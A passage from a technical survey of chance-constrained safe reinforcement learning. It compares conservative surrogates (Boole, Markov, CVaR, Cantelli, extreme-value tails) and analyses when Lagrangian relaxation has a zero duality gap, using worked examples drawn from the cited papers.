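$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbf 1\{s_t\text{ safe}\}\Big]\;\ge\;1-\frac{\delta}{T+1}.$$

With T = 20 and δ = 0.05, on average 99.76% of the steps must be safe to guarantee that 95% of trajectories are.

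Chen and colleagues also bound the loss of return. Let V_sur be the best return under the surrogate, λ_sur the price that attains the dual value of the surrogate problem, and V\* the best return under the chance constraint. Then

$$V_{\text{sur}}\;\le\;V^{*}\;\le\;V_{\text{sur}}+\lambda_{\text{sur}}\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1}.$$

The left side holds because the surrogate is conservative. For the right side, the average share of safe steps is never below the probability that all steps are safe, so every policy that meets the chance constraint has an average share of at least 1 − δ. Relaxing the surrogate's threshold from 1 − δ/(T + 1) to 1 − δ lowers it by δT/(T + 1), which improves the optimal value by at most λ_sur per unit. This last step requires the surrogate problem to have no duality gap, which Chen and colleagues ensure by assuming that the policy class can represent every memoryless policy.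 A class that only approximates them, such as a large neural network, adds a small error.

Judging by the bound, the two problems seem to become equivalent as δ approaches zero, though Chen and colleagues caution that λ_sur depends on δ. It also depends on the length of the task. One unsafe step changes the average share by 1/(T + 1), so if avoiding that step reduces the return by κ, λ_sur is κ(T + 1) and the bound is κδT. For a fixed κ, the possible loss therefore grows in proportion to the horizon.

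Chen and colleagues tried weights between 40 and 250 on the average share in their navigation task with five obstacles. With a weight of 100, δ = 0.05 and T = 20, the bound is about 4.8 units, or 0.24 per step, while their trained policies earned about −2 per step. The bound shrank as the safety level approached 1. It did not shrink in the longer task with one large obstacle and a simpler policy, where they tried weights up to 3,000.

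Boole's inequality also works across several constraints. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) trained a controller for a simulated 320-megawatt nuclear reactor that had to follow changes in electricity demand while keeping two temperatures within limits. They summed the risks over 2,250 time steps and both limits, then replaced the plain sum with a discounted one and limited it to δ(1 − γ) for each temperature. The discounted constraint is still conservative if γ is at least about 0.9974, because every weight γᵗ/(1 − γ) is then at least 1.

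The second replacement is much stricter than the undiscounted sum. With γ = 0.9974 and δ = 0.05, it allows a violation probability of at most 0.013% at the first step, where the undiscounted sum would allow 5%. Sun and colleagues call the constraint over-conservative, but they report that their controller had the lowest violation rate and the smallest violations of those they compared.

### What repeated penalties do to a policy

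Boole's surrogate applies a penalty λ for every unsafe step, whereas the exact relaxation applies it once per failed trajectory. Schmid and colleagues compared the two in simulation, taking the repeated penalty from a 2015 method that Ono and colleagues developed for robotic space exploration.

Two of the tasks use a unicycle model, a vehicle that moves at constant speed and is controlled only through its heading. Random disturbances push it off course for 20 steps, and the goal is to minimize its squared distance from a central point. In the third task, a fishery must catch as much as possible over 100 steps while always keeping at least 13 units of fish alive.

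| Task | Required safety | Penalty for every unsafe step | One penalty per failed trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first layout (cost) | 0.9 | 7,580 | 7,260 |
| Unicycle, cheapest area forbidden (cost) | 0.6 | 5,822 | 4,122 |
| Fishery (catch) | 0.75 | 121.69 | 130.13 |

In the first layout and the fishery, Schmid and colleagues adjusted each penalty weight until both policies had the same true safety, so the difference comes only from how the penalty counts violations. In the second layout, they ran the 2015 method in full, including its use of Boole's inequality to judge whether a policy is safe enough.

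With the repeated penalty, a unicycle that enters the forbidden area leaves it as quickly as possible, because each further step there adds another λ to the penalty. With the single penalty, the forbidden area no longer affects its path after the first violation, which accounts for the 4% lower cost in the first layout. If more time in that area does more harm, the policy trained with the repeated penalty may be better despite its higher cost.

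In the second layout, at a required safety of only 0.1, the full 2015 method has a cost of 4,113. Measuring the true safety but keeping the repeated penalty lowers the cost to 3,330, and applying the penalty only once lowers it to 1,522. Most of the excess cost therefore comes from repeating the penalty, which a more accurate safety estimate can't fix.

The repeated penalty can even favour the less safe of two policies. Schmid and colleagues give an example with three time steps and two policies of equal cost. One fails with probability 0.1, at the first step, and then stays unsafe to the end. The other fails with probability 0.2, but only at the last step. The expected penalties are 0.3λ and 0.2λ, so the second policy has the lower penalty for any positive λ, however large.

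In the fishery, a population below 13 units almost never recovers. With repeated penalties, a crash at step 20 therefore leads to about 80 penalties, while a crash near the end leads to one or two, so the policy trained this way keeps the fish alive until the last few steps and then wipes them out. The policy trained with a single penalty fishes harder early on, and if the population comes close to collapse, it catches whatever is left. With Boole's inequality as the safety test, the fishery problem has no solution, because no policy can bring the average number of unsafe steps down to 0.25.

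### Bounds for a cost budget

For a limit on the probability that total cost C exceeds a budget d, several surrogates follow from one observation. For any number η below d,

$$\mathbf 1\{C>d\}\;\le\;\frac{(C-\eta)^{+}}{d-\eta},$$

where (x)⁺ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. If C is above d, the fraction is more than 1, and otherwise it is at least 0. Taking averages on both sides gives an upper bound on the probability of exceeding the budget.

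If costs are never negative, setting η = 0 gives Markov's inequality, P(C > d) ≤ E[C]/d. Keeping the average cost at or below δd therefore keeps the probability of exceeding the budget d at or below δ. With a budget of 100 and δ = 0.05, the average can be at most 5. This rules out a policy that always costs exactly 90, even though it never exceeds the budget.

A better choice of η leads to conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst share δ of trajectories. The bound is at most δ exactly when η + E[(C − η)⁺]/δ ≤ d, and CVaR is the smallest value that the left side can take:

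$$\text{CVaR}_{\delta}(C)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)^{+}\big]\Big\}.$$

Limiting CVaR to d therefore guarantees the chance constraint, and for non-negative costs this limit is never stricter than the constraint derived from Markov's inequality. However, CVaR also depends on how far the worst trajectories exceed the budget. If a policy has a cost of 1,000 in 1% of trajectories and zero in the rest, its CVaR at δ = 0.05 is 200. With a budget of 100, the policy fails the CVaR limit even though it exceeds the budget in only 1% of trajectories and the chance constraint allows 5%.

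Cantelli's inequality uses only the mean m and standard deviation σ of the total cost. Suppose the budget is above the mean. Applying Markov's inequality to the square (C − m + u)², for any u ≥ 0, gives

$$\mathbb{P}(C\ge d)\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^{2}+u^{2}}{(d-m+u)^{2}}.$$

The right side is smallest at u = σ²/(d − m), where it equals σ²/(σ² + (d − m)²). This is at most δ if

$$d-m\;\ge\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}.$$

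At δ = 0.05, the mean has to be at least √19, or about 4.36, standard deviations below the budget, whereas 1.64 would be enough for a normal distribution. At δ = 0.01, the figures are 9.95 and 2.33. The required margin is larger because the bound assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. No bound based only on the mean and variance can be tighter, because this one holds with equality for a cost with just two possible values.

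The next table shows the highest average cost that each constraint allows if the total cost is close to normal with a standard deviation of 10, the budget is 100 and δ = 0.05.

| Constraint | Highest average cost allowed |
|---|---|
| Chance constraint | 83.6 |
| CVaR | 79.4 |
| Cantelli | 56.4 |
| Markov | 5 |

None of these bounds improves on Boole's inequality for the joint constraint if the cost is the number of unsafe steps. When that number averages less than 1, the best η is 0 and the CVaR bound is the same as Boole's. Cantelli's bound can be much looser. For policy X, it limits the failure probability to 86%, while Boole's limits it to 20% and the true value is 1%. For policy Y, both give the exact value of 20%.

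### Training on the mean and variance

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) introduces Canary, a training algorithm built around Cantelli's inequality. Because the variance of the total cost isn't a sum over steps, Canary uses the square of the total, which is such a sum if the state includes the running total y. Without discounting, a new cost c raises the square from y² to (y + c)², and Canary records the increase, c² + 2yc, as a second cost at every step. The mean and the second moment are then both expected costs, and together they determine the variance.

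Each update can change the action probabilities only slightly, so that trajectories from the old policy still predict the costs of the new one. If no update within this range is predicted to satisfy the constraints, Canary ignores the reward for that update. It lowers the mean cost if no update in the range is predicted to bring it within the budget, and otherwise reduces the violation of the Cantelli constraint.

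The main advantage of an easier constraint is that more trajectories contribute to the estimate. When we estimate the violation probability p by counting violations in n trajectories, the squared relative error is proportional to 1/(pn). For CVaR it is proportional to 1/(δn), and for the Cantelli constraint to 1/(fn), where f is the share of trajectories with any cost at all. Every trajectory uses some battery, so f is 1 if the cost is battery use, but if the cost comes only from collisions, f can be as small as p, and the advantage disappears.

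Tangri and Calliess tested Canary with a violation limit of 2% on three simulated tasks, with 30 training runs each. EcoAnt uses a four-legged robot with a limited battery, PointGoal requires navigating around hazards, and IcyLake takes place on a 4 × 4 grid with icy tiles. Canary extends CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization), which limits the violation probability directly in these tests. Each cell gives the average violation probability in the second half of training, the share of runs that stayed within 2%, and the return.

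| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint (PPO) | 69.4% / 0% / 1,321 | 51.2% / 0% / 69.0 | 30.8% / 0% / 1.00 |
| Violation probability (CPO) | 3.0% / 0% / 203 | 6.0% / 0% / 12.1 | 4.1% / 7% / 0.96 |
| CVaR (CVaR-CPO) | 3.8% / 0% / 123 | 1.5% / 87% / 6.4 | 2.0% / 53% / 0.93 |
| Canary | 0.2% / 100% / 81 | 1.1% / 87% / 4.0 | 1.6% / 87% / 0.67 |

Canary was the only method with an average below 2% on all three tasks, but its returns were lower than those of CPO and CVaR-CPO on each. A fairer test of the surrogate would tighten the other methods' limits until all the methods were equally safe, then compare returns.

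Canary was also safe on EcoAnt and PointGoal without satisfying the Cantelli constraint. At δ = 0.02, that constraint requires a margin of 7 standard deviations. The median margins were 6.1 and 5.0, and every run on these two tasks ended up violating it. At those margins, Cantelli bounds the violation probability at 2.6% and 3.8%. The observed rates were lower because the inequality is loose for these costs. A normal approximation would have been far less accurate, since it predicts rates of about 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷.

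Cantelli's guarantee holds for the true mean and variance, but an algorithm has only estimates of them. Suppose a trajectory has a cost of 200 with probability 3% and 10 otherwise, and the budget is 100. In about one in five batches of 50 trajectories, every trajectory has a cost of 10. The estimated variance is then zero, so the policy appears to meet any limit on the probability of exceeding the budget, although it violates a 2% limit. Restoring the guarantee would require confidence bounds on both the mean and the variance, which require a known range of costs.

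Tangri and Calliess prove a limit on how far one update can violate the Cantelli constraint. They note that the proof leaves out errors in the estimated moments and in the predicted effects of an update. The limit also grows to infinity as the cost discount factor approaches 1, the value they used in their experiments.

The binomial test from the previous section avoids these problems because it counts only failures. The extra margin from a conservative surrogate makes that test easier to pass.

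### Fitting the tail

A limit on the 1 − δ quantile of total cost is the chance constraint in another form, but a high quantile is hard to estimate from few trajectories. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use extreme value theory, which describes the distribution of rare, large values. For many distributions, the amount by which a value exceeds a threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution once the threshold is high enough:

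$$\mathbb{P}(\text{excess}\le x)\;\approx\;1-\Big(1+\frac{\xi x}{\kappa}\Big)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here κ sets the scale and ξ sets the weight of the tail. The algorithm, EVO, sets the threshold at the expected cost, fits κ and ξ to the costs above it, and calculates a high quantile of the excess. The expected cost plus this quantile must be at most d.

For example, suppose the expected cost is 15, 40% of trajectories exceed it, and the designer wants the 98% quantile, which 5% of those trajectories exceed. With κ = 4 and ξ = 0.2, the fitted excess is 16.4 and the quantile is 31.4. The quantile would be 38.1 with ξ = 0.4, and it falls to 27.0 as ξ approaches 0. Small samples give uncertain values of ξ, which can change the estimated quantile considerably.

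EVO also replays trajectories with extreme rewards or costs more often during training, and adds old trajectories to the sample used to fit the tail. To correct for the change of policy, it multiplies each old cost by the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. This correction can preserve the average cost but not the tail of the distribution. For example, an old cost of 30 with a ratio of 0.5 enters the fit as 15, even though a cost of 15 may never have occurred.

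Gao and colleagues trained EVO on navigation and locomotion tasks with a cost limit of 25, using six runs per method. In the navigation tasks, its average cost soon fell below the limit and stayed there, and its returns were similar to CPO's. WCSAC, a CVaR method that assumes normally distributed costs, exceeded the limit on two tasks. Replacing EVO's fitted tail with a constant margin also kept costs within the limit but lowered the return. In one task, EVO still worked with only 10 samples to fit the tail.

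The paper describes EVO as having zero constraint violations, but this refers to expected cost. One theorem gives a margin that keeps the next policy's expected cost within the limit, and the learning curves show average costs. Neither bounds the share of trajectories with costs above 25. A second theorem bounds that share, but it assumes that the Pareto distribution is exact. The approximation is reliable only for high thresholds, and the expected cost is usually a low threshold. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme costs are not much larger than ordinary ones. When the tail is estimated, the quantile constraint is therefore a useful training signal, but it does not guarantee a limit on the failure probability.

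### Optimised certainty equivalents

CVaR belongs to a larger family of risk measures, the optimised certainty equivalents. For a random cost Z, they have the form

$$\rho(Z)=\inf_{\eta}\big\{\eta+\mathbb{E}[g(Z-\eta)]\big\},$$

where the function g determines how strongly large costs count. The choice g(u) = u⁺/β gives CVaR for the worst share β, and g(u) = u gives the ordinary average. With g(u) = eᵘ − 1, the result is the logarithm of the average of e^Z, an exponential measure like the one that Howard and Matheson used in 1972.

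*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) trains policies under such constraints with a partial Lagrangian relaxation. For a fixed η, the risk of the cost c(s, a) is the average of η + g(c(s, a) − η), so the constraint becomes an ordinary expected-cost constraint with a modified cost. The method relaxes this constraint with a multiplier λ and searches for η separately, so the relaxation is only partial. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy for given η and λ, which are then adjusted by small gradient steps.

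For a fixed η, the relaxation has no duality gap if Slater's condition holds, meaning that some policy satisfies the constraint with strict inequality. The method as a whole is exact if the condition holds for every η in some closed, bounded interval that contains the best η and has more than one point. (With several risk measures, η is a vector and the interval becomes a convex set.) The designer doesn't know this interval in advance and has to search from a reasonable starting point. Outside it, the relaxation may give only an approximate solution. A neural-network policy adds an error that depends on how well it can approximate other policies. The convergence proof covers near-stationary points, which need not be global optima. It remains an open problem whether the full relaxation, with η included, is always exact.

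The exactness applies to the risk constraint, not to a chance constraint on the trajectory. Lee and colleagues apply the risk measure to the cost of a single step, with steps weighted by how often the policy visits each state and action. Policies X and Y are both unsafe at 1% of steps, so every risk measure of this kind gives them the same value, even though Y fails 20 times as often. If a step costs 1 when it is unsafe and 0 otherwise, the CVaR is p/β as long as the share p of unsafe steps is below β, so limiting the CVaR only limits p. In an undiscounted task, limiting p to δ/(T + 1) guarantees joint safety, but this is the same as Boole's surrogate.

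The experiments measured safety by the average cost of the last ten evaluation episodes. This average was zero in all four navigation tasks, compared with 38 to 207 for an unconstrained policy. The reward fell from 24.29 to 2.58 in a task where the robot had to reach buttons, and rose from 0.93 to 2.42 in one where it had to push an object. Ten safe episodes are weak evidence of a low failure probability, because even if all ten came from the same policy, the upper bound on that probability at 95% confidence would be 26%.

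## When does the relaxation give the exact optimum?

A conservative surrogate makes the problem easier but usually lowers the return. Lagrangian relaxation of the chance constraint itself may avoid this loss, because the dual value equals the constrained optimum under certain conditions. These conditions are easiest to see in a diagram.

### Policies as points and prices as slopes

Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its safety probability S on the horizontal axis and its expected return V on the vertical axis. For a fixed multiplier λ, points with the same Lagrangian value lie on a line with slope −λ, and higher lines have larger values. The policies that maximise the Lagrangian therefore lie on the highest such line that still touches the set of points. At S = 1 − δ the safety margin is zero, so the height of that line there is d(λ).

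A different price tilts the line. The dual value D is the lowest height at S = 1 − δ that any tilt gives, while the constrained optimum V\* is the height of the highest point at or to the right of S = 1 − δ. To compare the two, let

$$v(p)=\sup\{V(\pi): S(\pi)\ge p\}$$

be the highest return available with a safety of at least p, so that V\* = v(1 − δ). The graph of v is the frontier of the set. It never rises as p increases, because a stricter requirement leaves fewer policies. If the frontier is concave, a line can rest on it at 1 − δ, and D equals V\*. If it has a dent there, every touching line passes above the dent, and the distance between line and frontier is the duality gap.

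For policies A and C from the earlier example, the line through both points is at a return of 6 when safety is 0.90, the required level. Suppose a third policy has a safety of exactly 0.90. If its return is 7, it lies above the line and maximizes the Lagrangian for every multiplier between 30 and 50, so the gap is zero. If its return is 5, it is still the best single policy that meets the constraint, but it doesn't maximize the Lagrangian for any multiplier. The dual value stays at 6, so the gap is 1.

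### Why mixing removes the dents

Schmid and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero for tasks with a fixed horizon if the policy can be randomised and can depend on whether a violation has occurred. As shown earlier, the safety flag turns the safety probability into an expected final reward, S(π) = E[b_T], so return and safety are both averages over trajectories.

Suppose a mixed policy draws policy πᵢ with probability ηᵢ before the start. Its averages are

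$$V=\sum_i \eta_i V(\pi_i),\qquad S=\sum_i \eta_i S(\pi_i),$$

so its point is the weighted average of the points of its components. The points of all mixed policies therefore form the convex hull of the deterministic policies' points, which is the shape that a rubber band makes when stretched around them. The upper edge of a convex set is concave, so the frontier has no dents.

This averaging works for any collection of policies, including memoryless ones. The backward recursion still needs the flag, and the optimum may be lower if the collection excludes policies that react to a violation.

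A policy that randomises at every step is equivalent to a mixed policy, because all its random draws can be made before the first step. Once those draws are fixed, the remaining rule is deterministic. The convex hull therefore covers every randomised policy, including those that use the whole history.

The rest of the proof uses the line that rests on the frontier at 1 − δ. Let −λ\* be its slope. The whole frontier lies on or below it:

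$$v(p)\;\le\;V^{*}-\lambda^{*}\big(p-(1-\delta)\big)\quad\text{for every attainable } p.$$

No policy earns more than the frontier at its own level of safety, so V(π) ≤ v(S(π)). Combining the two inequalities gives

$$L(\pi,\lambda^{*})=V(\pi)+\lambda^{*}\big(S(\pi)-(1-\delta)\big)\;\le\;V^{*}$$

for every policy π, and hence d(λ\*) ≤ V\*. Weak duality gives the opposite inequality, so the two are equal and the gap is zero. The argument needs a line with a finite slope. A concave curve has one at every point strictly inside its range, but it may not have one at the right-hand end, where the required safety is the highest that any policy can reach.

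An optimal policy can be made by mixing at most two deterministic policies. The Lagrangian of a mixture is the average of its components' Lagrangians, so a mixture optimizes the Lagrangian at λ\* only if each component does. These components all lie on the same touching line. If none has a safety of exactly 1 − δ, mixing one above that level with one below it in the right proportion reaches it. With m constraints, the same reasoning gives at most m + 1 policies.

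Schmid and colleagues claim more broadly that two deterministic policies suffice for any point that mixed policies can reach, which is too strong. Suppose the only deterministic policies are A, C and a third that earns 0 with a safety of 0.80. Drawing each with equal probability earns 4 with a safety of about 0.87. This point lies inside the triangle formed by the three policies, so no mixture of two of them reaches it. The error doesn't affect their main result, because an optimal point lies on the edge.

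### Expected-cost constraints

For expected-cost constraints, a memoryless policy that randomises at each step can replace the coin toss before the start. This follows from the proof in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019), which covers problems that maximise one expected discounted reward while keeping others above set levels. Such a problem is not convex in the policy, because averaging the action probabilities of two policies does not average their returns.

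Suppose a robot has to turn right at two junctions in a row, and a left turn ends the run. One policy always turns right and succeeds, while another always turns left and fails. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that turns right half the time at each junction, so it succeeds in only 25% of runs. Choosing between the two original policies with a fair coin toss before each run gives a 50% success rate.

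To match the coin toss, the averaged policy has to take account of how often each original policy reaches each state. Only the first policy ever reaches the second junction, so the new policy should always turn right there. It then succeeds in 50% of runs. In general, the occupation measure

$$\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{P}(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

records how often a policy takes action a in state s, with less weight on later visits. Every expected discounted total is a weighted sum of these frequencies:

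$$V_i(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}r_i(s,a)\,\rho(s,a).$$

The occupation measures of all memoryless policies form a convex set, a result that Paternain and colleagues take from earlier work. The average ρ of two occupation measures is therefore the occupation measure of some memoryless policy, which takes action a in state s with probability ρ(s, a) / Σₐ′ ρ(s, a′). For example, if two policies have equal weight and the first visits a certain state four times as often as the second, the combined policy follows the first with probability 0.8 in that state.

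The proof then examines how the best return changes as the requirements change. The perturbation function P(ξ) is the best return after raising each requirement i by ξᵢ. With one requirement, it is the frontier with the required level moved to zero. Take the best policies for two sets of requirements, ξ¹ and ξ², and combine their occupation measures with weights μ and 1 − μ. The resulting policy meets the averaged requirements and earns the averaged return, so

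$$P\big(\mu\xi^{1}+(1-\mu)\xi^{2}\big)\;\ge\;\mu P(\xi^{1})+(1-\mu)P(\xi^{2}).$$

P is therefore concave. If the rewards are also bounded and at least one policy exceeds every requirement, the duality gap is zero.

For a chance constraint, the result in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) depends on having the safety flag in the state. Suppose a robot makes two moves, and each fast move causes a violation with probability 0.1. If a single coin toss decides whether the robot is "always fast" or "always careful", 9.5% of runs have at least one violation. A memoryless policy that picks a fast move half the time has the same average number of violations, but 9.75% of its runs have at least one, because its violations more often fall in different runs.

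A combined policy that sees the flag can match the coin toss exactly. After a first move without a violation, "always careful" is slightly more likely than "always fast" to have been chosen, so the combined policy moves fast with probability 0.474. After a violation, only "always fast" can have been chosen, so the combined policy always moves fast. It fails in 9.5% of runs.

The theorem also assumes discounted constraints, whereas a failure probability gives every violation the same weight. If the task has a fixed end, the designer can cancel the discount by adding the time to the state and dividing the cost of a violation by γᵗ. In a task with no end, this cost grows without limit, so the theorem no longer applies and a separate proof is needed.

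### What strict feasibility rules out

The requirement that some policy exceeds every limit is Slater's condition, which the method of Lee and colleagues also needs. For a chance constraint, it means that at least one policy has a safety above 1 − δ. The referee objected because textbooks usually state the condition for convex problems, where it already implies the zero duality gap that the theorem was supposed to prove. In their reply to NeurIPS, Paternain and colleagues explained that they assumed only that a strictly feasible policy exists, whether or not it is optimal. This does not imply that P is concave, so concavity still needs its own proof. The referee accepted that the result was not trivial but still considered the assumption strong, since a designer can presumably set the requirements at any level.

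For a single chance constraint with known transition probabilities, the designer already computes the safest policy before the bisection, and the condition holds if that policy's safety is above 1 − δ. The condition cannot hold when δ = 0, because no policy has a safety above 1.

A problem without a strictly feasible policy can have a gap even if its frontier is concave. Schmid and colleagues sketch a case in which policies can come arbitrarily close to the required safety with little loss of return, but reaching it exactly lowers the return by a further fixed amount. Suppose policies just below a safety of 0.90 have a return of 6, the only policy at 0.90 has a return of 5, and none is safer. For any multiplier λ > 0, a policy that falls short of 0.90 by less than 1/λ has a higher Lagrangian than the policy at 0.90. The dual value is therefore 6, while the constrained optimum is 5.

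Adding a policy with a safety of 0.91 would remove this gap, however little reward it earns. Mixing a small share of it with a policy just below 0.90 reaches the required safety and still earns almost 6. The gap can't arise in problems with finitely many states, actions and steps, because the convex hull is a polygon that includes its edges. With A and C, no policy can exceed a required safety of 1.00, yet any multiplier above 40 selects C.

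The bisection interval has a finite upper end because a strictly feasible policy limits the price. If policy π† exceeds the required safety by a margin m, the dual function is at least V(π†) + λm, which gives a tighter limit:

$$\lambda^{*}\;\le\;\frac{D-V(\pi^{\dagger})}{m}.$$

In the original example, with a required safety of 0.90, C has a margin of 0.10 and the bound is (6 − 2)/0.10 = 40, which is the exact value of the multiplier. With a margin of 0.001 and the same returns, the bound would be 4,000.

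If the required safety is the highest attainable, a large multiplier λ still yields a policy that comes close to it. Schmid and colleagues show that the shortfall in safety is at most the difference between the policy's return and the safest policy's return, divided by λ. If that difference is 8, λ = 800 brings the policy within one percentage point of the highest attainable safety.

### Two later theorems

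*Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Patil, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) proves that the duality gap is zero for systems that move continuously under random disturbances. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, August 2026) proves this for tasks that have no end.

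| | Patil and colleagues | Cordiano, He and De Schutter |
|---|---|---|
| Time | continuous, with a fixed end | separate steps, with no end |
| Cost after a violation | none, because the run stops | continues |
| Extra memory | none, apart from the time | safety flag, first-violation variable and current discount |
| Strictly feasible policy | assumed | assumed |
| Source of the zero gap | one best policy per price, with a failure probability that varies continuously | mixed policies |
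| Main restriction | noise must match the controls and their cost | continuous dynamics and costs, with closed and bounded safe and action sets |

In the continuous-time problem, the state x follows

$$dx=f\,dt+G\,u\,dt+\Sigma\,dw,$$

where f describes the motion without control, u is the control, w is random noise, and the matrices G and Σ determine how the control and the noise act on the state. Control has a quadratic cost with weights R. The theorem requires

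$$\Sigma\Sigma^{\top}=\kappa\,G R^{-1}G^{\top}$$

for some constant κ > 0. The noise can then act only in directions that the controls can also influence, and control must be cheaper where the noise is stronger. For example, if sideways gusts on a drone have twice the variance of forward gusts, sideways control must cost half as much. Patil and colleagues consider the cost requirement fairly mild, since the designer can still adjust the other costs. They acknowledge that the restriction on noise is more serious, because it excludes uncertainty in states that the controls affect only indirectly.

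Under this condition, each value of the Lagrange multiplier has exactly one best policy. The proof also requires that policy's failure probability to change continuously with the multiplier. If the policy at the optimal multiplier failed too often, the best policy at a slightly larger multiplier would too, so increasing the multiplier would improve the dual value, which contradicts its optimality. The same argument in reverse rules out a positive optimal multiplier whose policy is safer than required. The policy at the optimal multiplier therefore either fails with probability exactly δ or meets the constraint with a multiplier of zero. In both cases it solves the constrained problem without mixing policies.

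Patil and colleagues leave continuity as a conjecture, but it seems to follow from their own sampling formula. They estimate the failure probability by simulating the system without control and giving each trajectory a weight that falls exponentially with its cost. Let A be the average weight from safe trajectories and B the average weight from failed ones before the penalty, where each average counts the other kind of trajectory as zero. At price λ, the failure probability is then

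$$q(\lambda)=\frac{B\,e^{-\lambda/\kappa}}{A+B\,e^{-\lambda/\kappa}}.$$

This is continuous in λ and approaches zero as λ rises, provided the uncontrolled system has some chance of staying safe. A strictly feasible policy then exists for any δ above zero, so the second assumption also holds. Solving the formula for the best λ gives κ ln(B(1 − δ)/(Aδ)) if that is positive, whereas the published algorithm approaches the best λ by repeated updates.

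In one simulation, a robot moves on a plane with κ = 0.01. With a failure penalty of 0.05, the best controls pushed it towards the obstacle or the outer boundary from most positions, because a run stops accumulating cost when it fails. With a penalty of 0.13, they steered it towards the goal. According to the formula, the odds of failure from any starting point are about 3,000 times lower with the larger penalty.

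For infinite-horizon tasks, Cordiano, He and De Schutter prove that the duality gap is zero by mixing policies. They minimise cost, and they show that choosing at random between near-optimal policies for a slightly stricter and a slightly looser limit makes the perturbation function convex. Their proof doesn't require any policy to attain the optimum exactly. The paper states Slater's condition as feasibility under a looser limit, which even an infeasible problem could satisfy. This appears to be a misprint, because the proof needs feasibility under a stricter limit.

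### When a single policy is enough

As noted earlier, the claim by Cordiano, He and De Schutter that their algorithm converges to a single feasible and optimal policy fails when policies tie. Let qⱼ be the failure probability of the policy in round j and αⱼ the step size of the price update. The proof first shows that, in the limit,

$$\frac{\sum_j\alpha_j(q_j-\delta)}{\sum_j\alpha_j}\;\le\;0.$$

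This bounds an average over the rounds, so a mixed policy that draws one of the policies at random, with probabilities proportional to the step sizes, satisfies the constraint in the limit. Mixing is unnecessary only under the assumption that the qⱼ converge to the final policy's own failure probability, and the proposition doesn't state this assumption.

The dual function shows when the assumption is reasonable. Its slope at multiplier λ is S(π) − (1 − δ), where π is the best policy for that λ. If the function is smooth at its minimum and the minimum is at a positive λ, the slope there is zero, so every best policy has a safety of exactly 1 − δ and is optimal on its own. If the function has a kink at its minimum, the slope jumps from negative to positive, and the safety of the best policy jumps from below 1 − δ to above it. For A and C, the slope changes from −0.1 to 0.1 at λ = 40. The paper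 proves that the dual function is continuous, which doesn't rule out a kink.

In problems with finitely many states, actions and steps, this assumption is very restrictive. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so they achieve only finitely many probabilities of staying safe. If the constraint affects the optimum, a single deterministic policy can be optimal at the best Lagrange multiplier and stay safe with probability exactly 1 − δ for only finitely many values of δ, and for every other value the designer has to mix policies.

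The relaxation is more likely to give the exact optimum in continuous problems, because a small change in the multiplier can lead to a small change in the controls. But the level of safety can still jump when a robot switches from a short, risky route to a long, safe one. In the simulated layout with the narrow slit, described earlier, the average cost under the standard formulation rose linearly with the required safety. The same multiplier is then optimal for every safety requirement along that line, and policies with very different levels of safety have the same Lagrangian value.

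A random starting position can smooth out such a switch. If the robot changes route at a different value of the Lagrange multiplier for each starting position, then raising the multiplier changes the route for only a few positions at a time, and average safety rises gradually. Cordiano, He and De Schutter fix the starting state and find a separate multiplier for each one, so their problem doesn't have this smoothing.

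### A checklist

All of these results assume that the designer can find the best policy for each multiplier. If a solver stops at a worse policy, the Lagrangian value it reports may not be an upper bound on V\*. For example, with policies A and C and a multiplier of 20, a solver that finds C instead of A reports 4, below the mixed optimum of 6. Because C is safer than required, the solver also lowers the multiplier when it should raise it.

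Before relying on a zero gap, a designer can check the following:

- The policy's input includes the safety flag, or the remaining budget if the constraint limits total cost. A run that stops at its first violation doesn't need the flag.
- The policy can randomise, either before the start or at each step. If the best policies just below and just above the best price have clearly different levels of safety, the designer should mix them.
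- The safest available policy has a safety above 1 − δ. A very small margin may require a very high price.
- The best return doesn't drop suddenly at the required safety. With mixed policies, a strictly feasible policy rules this out. To use a single policy without mixing, the designer also needs its safety to vary continuously with the price.
- The solver finds the best policy at each price, or its error has a known bound. If a policy's Lagrangian is within ε of the maximum and its safety is exactly 1 − δ, its return is within ε of the constrained optimum.

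## When is there a duality gap, and how large is it?

A duality gap can remain even when policies can use both memory and randomness, if the best return drops suddenly at the required safety level. Such a drop occurs when policies approach a limit that no policy attains. In the 2026 paper, Schmid and colleagues rule this out by assuming a closed safe set, a closed and bounded action set, and costs and transitions that vary continuously, which together ensure that some policy attains the optimum. Gaps more often come from restrictions on the policy, and small examples show exactly how large these gaps are.

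### When the policy cannot randomise

The designer must choose one of three policies and use it in every episode: A (return 10, safety 0.80) and C (return 2, safety 1.00) from before, or a new policy B (return 4, safety 0.90). The required safety is 0.90, so A is not safe enough. B meets the requirement exactly and has a higher return than C, so the constrained optimum is 4.

B meets the constraint with no margin, so its Lagrangian is 4 for every λ. The Lagrangians of A and C, 10 − 0.1λ and 2 + 0.1λ, sum to 12, so the larger is always at least 6. B therefore never maximizes the Lagrangian, the dual value is 6, and the gap is 2. A designer who searches only over λ will find A and C and end up with C, whose return is half of B's.

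The gap depends on how much safety is required. As the requirement rises, the dual value falls steadily along the line from A to C, while the return of the best single policy falls in jumps.

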